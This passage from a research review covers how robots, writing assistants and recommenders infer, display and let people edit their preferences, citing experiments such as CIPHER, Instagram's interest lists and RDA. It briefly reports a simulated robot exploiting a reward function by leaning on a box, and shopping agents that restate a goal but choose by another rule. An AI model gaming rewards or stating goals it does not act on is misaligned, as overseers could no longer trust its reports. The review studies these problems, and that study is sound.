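| Trust from 0 to 1, no information | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Performance, good starting estimate | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Performance, no information | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Only the differences in the second row are significant. When the system knew nothing about people at the start, adapting also reduced their workload and made them feel they were performing better, although the measured scores did not differ significantly. People were free to ignore the advice, and the screen showed enough information for them to decide for themselves. They probably made much the same choices with all three systems, and the adapting one's advice matched those choices more often.

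The system had little left to learn when its starting estimate was good. People said they would rely less on the adapting system than on the one that never learned (3.70 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.012). The researchers suspect that its small adjustments made it harder to predict. The system never showed its weights, so people could not tell why its advice had shifted. Displaying the weights might have helped. These experiments cover only the learning half of a two-way exchange.

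Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) report the 24-person experiment again in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* and add simulations. Mismatched weights damaged the simulated people's trust only when threats were common. Even with matched weights, trust was generally low when the person and the system were both extremely cautious, because the system planned for possible threats but the person judged its advice by the outcome. If a site turns out to be empty, the advice to wait for the armoured robot looks like a waste of time, even to someone who would have wanted to wait.

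There is some evidence that a wrong estimate also hurts performance. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) includes a study of robots that planned for either a risk-seeking or a risk-averse partner. When the robot misjudged its partner, the team earned less reward and completed fewer tasks, both in simulation and with real people. This result differs from the Michigan group's, perhaps because its participants could overrule bad advice before it did damage.

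A study that measures only trust can't use it as a stand-in for performance. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) found that, among its simulated teams, the scenario with an unreliable robot had the highest trust and the worst performance, while the most productive scenario had the lowest trust.

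## Language-model agents that state a goal in words for people to edit

The commanders in the scout experiment could reject a plan, but they had no way to say what was wrong with the priorities behind it. An agent built on a language model can write its estimate of the objective as text, such as "Keep the cup away from the laptop, even if the trip takes longer", and let the person rewrite it. The person can do this without knowing what a weight is, and can mention things the designers never listed as features, for example by adding "and don't let it tip on the wide turn".

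The drawback is that the estimate is less tightly linked to the behaviour. If the cup robot's weight on closeness is 0.65, anyone who knows how the four routes score can calculate that it will take route B. Nobody can do that calculation from the sentence, because a language model has to interpret it. Even if the sentence describes exactly what the person wants, the model may allow a longer trip than they meant or ignore the sentence altogether.

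### Letting the language model ask

People often leave things out when they describe a preference, so one approach is to have the model interview them. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 ask people about three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the condition, the model made up examples for the person to judge, asked yes-or-no questions or asked open-ended ones. The researchers prompted it to ask something informative and easy to answer, rather than having it calculate information gain.

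After five minutes, GPT-4 used the transcript to predict the person's answers to new test cases. The score was the probability it gave to the answer the person chose, so a prediction of 80% for "yes" earned 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. The researchers recalculated the score for every minute of the interview to give credit for learning quickly.

The study had 388 participants. In seven of ten comparisons, the interviews did better by this measure than a paragraph people wrote about their own preferences. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph on all three subjects, although the study was too small to establish this for the moral questions. People generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing. For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information. This may have been chance, but some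 people also described their preferences wrongly. One wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

The interview ended without a summary for the person to check, so it covers only part of a two-way exchange. Li and colleagues looked for signs that talking to the model had changed people's views. On each test question, about the same share of people said yes whether they had been interviewed or had written a paragraph. This suggests that five minutes of questions did not push people's answers in one direction overall, but comparing groups would miss opposite changes that cancelled out. A model that states a conclusion might also influence people more than one that only asks questions.

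### Descriptions learned from edits

People who use a writing assistant often correct its drafts anyway. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, use those corrections to learn a written description of what the person likes. Their framework is called PRELUDE, and their algorithm for it, CIPHER, has five steps:

1. It finds the earlier documents most similar to the new one and retrieves the descriptions it stored with them.
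2. A language model merges these into one description, such as "concise, with bullet points".
3. The assistant writes a draft with that description in its prompt.
4. The user edits the draft.
5. If the edits are small, CIPHER stores the description unchanged. If they are large, the language model writes a new description that would explain them.

In the main experiments, GPT-4 played both the assistant and the user across 200 documents. The simulated user's preferences depended on the type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a playful story for news articles. The researchers counted how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the user had to insert, delete or replace.

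| What the assistant used | Edits to summaries | Edits to emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for every document, learned early on | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The user's true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER closed the gap between an agent that learns nothing and one that knows the true preference by about 37% for summaries and 78% for emails. Using a single description for every document made the summaries worse than using no description, probably because the description was wrong for most documents.

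The researchers also measured how often each description was closer to the true preference for its type of document than to the preference for any other type. For emails, the version of CIPHER that needed the least editing passed this test 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Another version passed 49% of the time but needed about 50% more editing. Results varied a lot between the three runs, so the ranking of the two versions could be due to chance. Still, correcting an inaccurate description might not improve the drafts much.

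Gao and colleagues suggest that users could read and change the description, but users in these experiments edited only the drafts. A test with three people, who followed preferences the researchers gave them, had results similar to the simulations. They left 60% of CIPHER's drafts unedited, compared with 77% of drafts written with the true preference.

### What it means when nobody edits

CIPHER treats an unedited draft as a sign that its description was right. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, show that this can be risky. They asked people to revise ten AI-written summaries for a particular audience, either children watching TV or busy managers. Of the 64 people who finished, 18 took less than five minutes, too little time to read the instructions and the summaries. Another 16 left the first summary unchanged, although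 the system had not yet learned anything about what they wanted.

The researchers excluded both groups, which left 30 people. Some of the 16 may have liked the first summary, but an agent in everyday use can't easily tell them from people who didn't read it. If it worked like CIPHER, it would count both as approval.

Two of the three systems in the experiment learned from edits, and one of these kept a written list of the person's preferences. That system was the only one whose last summary needed significantly less change than its first (p = 0.003). However, only eight people used it, and they all seem to have edited just by cutting sentences, so they may have been tired rather than satisfied. One entry the model wrote was "the user shortened the summary significantly". The entry was true, and most people who read it would probably approve it, but it didn't specify a length, and later summaries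 did not get shorter.

Gröner and Chiou ran the same task with GPT-4o as the user, and it edited quite differently from people. Its revised summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for those revised by people. This difference is a reason to be cautious about the large reductions in editing in CIPHER's simulations. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), a more recent theoretical paper, also leaves a study with people to future work.

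People edited little even when the text was supposed to express their own opinion. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers had to change an AI-written paragraph until it reflected what they thought. They made so many fewer and smaller edits than expected that the researchers stopped measuring how much each writer edited and instead recorded whether they edited at all. The AI may have captured many opinions well, or the writers may have settled for something close enough, as people often do with other displays.

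Careful readers can also make the wrong edit, because people sometimes misjudge their own preferences. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help to draft. Afterwards, participants ranked urgency as the most important of four factors, but it had almost no relation to their choices. The effort of writing the email was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.60. A rule based on participants' stated rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for a rule that weighted all four factors equally and 61.3% for one based on their behaviour.

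The differences are small, but what people said about their preferences was no more useful than equal weights. The timing of the question may matter too. People mentioned time pressure in 20% of the reasons they gave straight after a choice and in 66% of their reflections at the end. The reflections covered more topics, which explains some of the increase. Even so, an agent might learn more by asking for a correction when someone makes a decision than by asking them to maintain a general profile.

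### Feeds that list inferred interests

The largest deployed example covered here is Instagram's "Your Algorithm". Hypebeast's *Instagram Launches “Your Algorithm” Controls for Reels* (2025) reports that users of the app's short-video feed see a summary such as "Lately you've been into creativity, sports hype, fitness motivation, and skateboarding", and can boost or mute topics and add their own. Since June 2026, a change to the topic list has applied to the main feed, the short videos and the Explore page, according to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*.

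In *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes interests based on someone's recent activity, and the system keeps those that at least three events in the person's history support. The system stores the person's additions and removals separately, and these override later inferences until the person changes them. The cup robot doesn't protect edits this way, so if someone types in a value for w, the robot's next update can change it.

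393 people rated 7,261 displayed interests and judged about 88.5% to be accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from content they had viewed but weren't interested in, and 29% were interests that had passed. The person's history supports both kinds of entry, so the system needs the person to correct them.

The ratings cover only the displayed interests, which are selected from a longer list, and the recommender also uses patterns that the list doesn't describe. The list can also be accurate and still leave out many interests. Requiring three supporting events raised the share of interests that matched a reference profile from 70% to 77%, but reduced the share of that profile's interests that the system found from 46% to 29%. People rated these interests because the researchers asked them to, so the ratings don't show how many would open the list on their own.

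Some preferences don't fit the list. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, notes that people can't use the list to ask for more posts from accounts they follow. This is the same problem as the missing tilt feature in the cup task. Someone who wants more posts from friends can change only the topics, so the system will learn topic preferences they didn't mean to express.

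Similarly, some chat assistants let users read and delete the memories stored about them, and some coding agents write a plan and wait for approval before changing any files. A plan is easier to check than a list of interests, because the person can compare it with the finished work. But people can approve a plan as hastily as a summary.

### From a sentence to a reward function

A language model can translate an instruction for a robot into a reward function written in code, and the robot then learns by trial and error to get a high score on it. The model can make mistakes when writing the code, and the robot can find an unintended way to get a high score.

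Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, try to catch both kinds by having a model watch the result. Their system, RDA, uses GPT-5 as follows:

1. It splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several candidate reward functions.
2. It trains a simulated robot on each one.
3. It watches videos of the robots, scores every subtask and describes what went wrong.
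4. It rewrites the subtasks and the code of the best candidate, then repeats the process.

In one task, a humanoid robot had to stand behind a box, keep in contact with it and push it to a target. At one stage the robot leaned its torso on the box instead of using its hands. RDA changed the subtask "place both hands on the rear face of the box" to require continuous contact with both hands. It also multiplied the reward for moving the box forward by the contact of whichever hand was touching the box less, so a robot that used only one hand would get no reward for moving it.

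By the second round the robot delivered the package every time, but its behaviour initially scored only 0.30 out of 1 for following the instruction, so someone who checked only for delivery would have approved the wrong reward function. Later revisions raised the score to 0.68. Eureka, an earlier system that revises reward code using numerical results alone, scored 0.28. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 and Eureka 0.47, though Eureka completed the tasks slightly more often. The difference was much smaller on twelve shorter tabletop tasks, where RDA scored 0.95 and Eureka 0.87.

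No person took part in this loop. GPT-5 reviewed the videos and GPT-4.1, another model from the same company, gave the final scores, so the two may miss some of the same problems. A person could review the videos instead and type corrections such as "use both hands". FLEX, the robot method that edits features in response to typed complaints, already works much like this. But *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* explains that a language model writes the code that measures each new feature. People see only the robot's behaviour, so they can discover a mistake in the code only if it visibly affects that behaviour.

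Some instructions also don't fit into an ordinary reward function, which scores an action in a given situation without regard to which subtask the robot is working on. One example is "Wipe the table before you set it, and slow down only when you are carrying glasses to it." In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) use two reward functions for such instructions. One scores the choice of the next subtask, given the previous one, and the other scores how the robot carries out the current subtask. They prove that the pair can express preferences that a single ordinary reward function can't, and agents they trained this way followed instructions better. With only an ordinary reward function, a person could approve a sentence that the function can't represent.

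### Changing the text and measuring the behaviour

The clearest way to find out whether a text matters is to edit it and see what changes. Instagram users who added interests to their list and then watched more than ten videos that day received a matching video for an average of 79.6% of the added interests. Some of these videos would have appeared anyway. When Guo and colleagues took a random group of users and switched off every component that acts on added interests, the share fell by 33.5 percentage points.

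The two figures use slightly different definitions, but together they suggest that about 46% of new interests would have had a matching video even if the edit had done nothing. Someone who adds "painting" and then sees a painting video therefore has only weak evidence that the edit worked.

The evidence on removing interests is less complete. Muted interests reappeared 11.8% less often with a stronger filter than with the existing one, so some muted content had been getting through. People liked the content they requested more often than other recommendations (11.55% against 9.90%), but they skipped it more often and spent 10% less time on each video. What people say they want may differ from what holds their attention, and the list gives their stated wishes more influence.

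*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) reports on a system in which edits had almost no useful effect. The system writes a profile from a person's past film reviews and uses it to predict how they would rate other films. To test the effect of an edit, Mamie and van den Bergh replaced a profile about romantic comedies with one about crime and mystery, then compared the predictions for 110 films from each of three genres.

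| Genre | Change in predicted rating | Change in average position out of 330 |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | +0.059 | none |
| Action | +0.066 | 3.9 places down |
| Crime | +0.086 | 3.9 places up |

All the ratings rose, but the differences between genres were not statistically significant. Crime films went from 28% of the top 50 to 30%. To see why, it helps to split each prediction into parts:

predicted rating = average + effect of the film + effect of the profile + effect of the combination

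The profile's own effect adds the same amount to the prediction for every film, so it can't change their order. Only the last term, which depends on both the profile and the film, can make a crime profile favour crime films. That term accounted for 16.1% of the variation in predictions when the model saw descriptions of the films and 4.1% when it saw only titles, while the profile alone accounted for almost half. A person who edited this profile would see the predictions change and might assume the system had understood the edit.

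Mamie and van den Bergh attribute the failure to the way the system was trained, not to written profiles in general. It was trained to predict ratings for films that people had already chosen to watch, which did little to teach it which films they would choose. When it had to find a film the person had reviewed in a list with 99 others, it did little or no better than chance. A standard method that was trained to rank films and doesn't use a written profile did much better.

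Other recommenders do respond to edits, though sometimes in the wrong direction. Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026), in *SteerEval*, added sentences to film profiles asking for more or less of a genre or of upsetting content, such as films where a dog dies. They measured the chance that a random film with that content would rank above a random film without it:

| How the system ranks films | After asking for more | After asking for less |
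|---|---|---|
| A language model scores each film | +4.8 points | −2.7 points |
| Similarity between the profile and the film's description | +6.4 points | +4.7 points |

With the similarity method, asking not to see something made it more prominent, probably because a profile with the words "does not want to see movies where the dog dies" resembles the descriptions of those films more closely than a profile that never mentions dogs. A person who reread the profile would find nothing wrong with it. The language model in these tests was small and, by late 2026, outdated, so a newer one might follow such requests more strongly.

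Checks of the text alone would miss these failures. In *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026), two language models judged that automated edits to shopping profiles left the rest of the profile intact more than 98% of the time, but this result concerns only the wording. Asking people whether a profile describes them well isn't enough either. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music listeners in which listeners' answers to this question were only weakly correlated with how well the recommendations performed.

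### When the model reports its own goal

The designers of a recommender decide how the text enters the system and can test its effect. A language model's description of its own goal is harder to interpret, because the process that writes the description may not be the one that chooses the action. For example, the shopping agents in *CAVEAT* restated preferences correctly but chose by a different rule.

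Researchers can also look for the goal in the model's internal activity, though what they find there may not drive behaviour either. Mamie and van den Bergh tested this by pushing the film recommender's internal activity towards the pattern typical of crime profiles. They then used a *probe*, a simple classifier, to estimate from this activity which genre the profile favoured. The probe's probability for crime rose from 6% to 100%, but the average position of crime films moved by no more than 0.2 places out of 330. The rise was partly guaranteed, because the researchers had added the pattern the probe detects. Even so, anyone relying on the probe would have expected very different recommendations.

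Newer tools translate an agent's internal activity into ordinary sentences, which people could compare with the goal the agent states. But a translation may be wrong, and even a correct one may be as weakly related to the agent's behavior as the probe's reading was.

A translation could still give people a reason to investigate. If an agent says it is looking for the most durable laptop but the translation keeps mentioning price, the person could change the budget and see whether the agent picks a different laptop. The cup robot's owner can run a similar test without access to its internal activity. Before filling the cup, they can delete the laptop from the stated goal, leaving only the quick trip, and ask the robot to plan again. It should switch to route A, the fastest. If it still plans to take route B, something other than the stated goal is keeping it away from the laptop.
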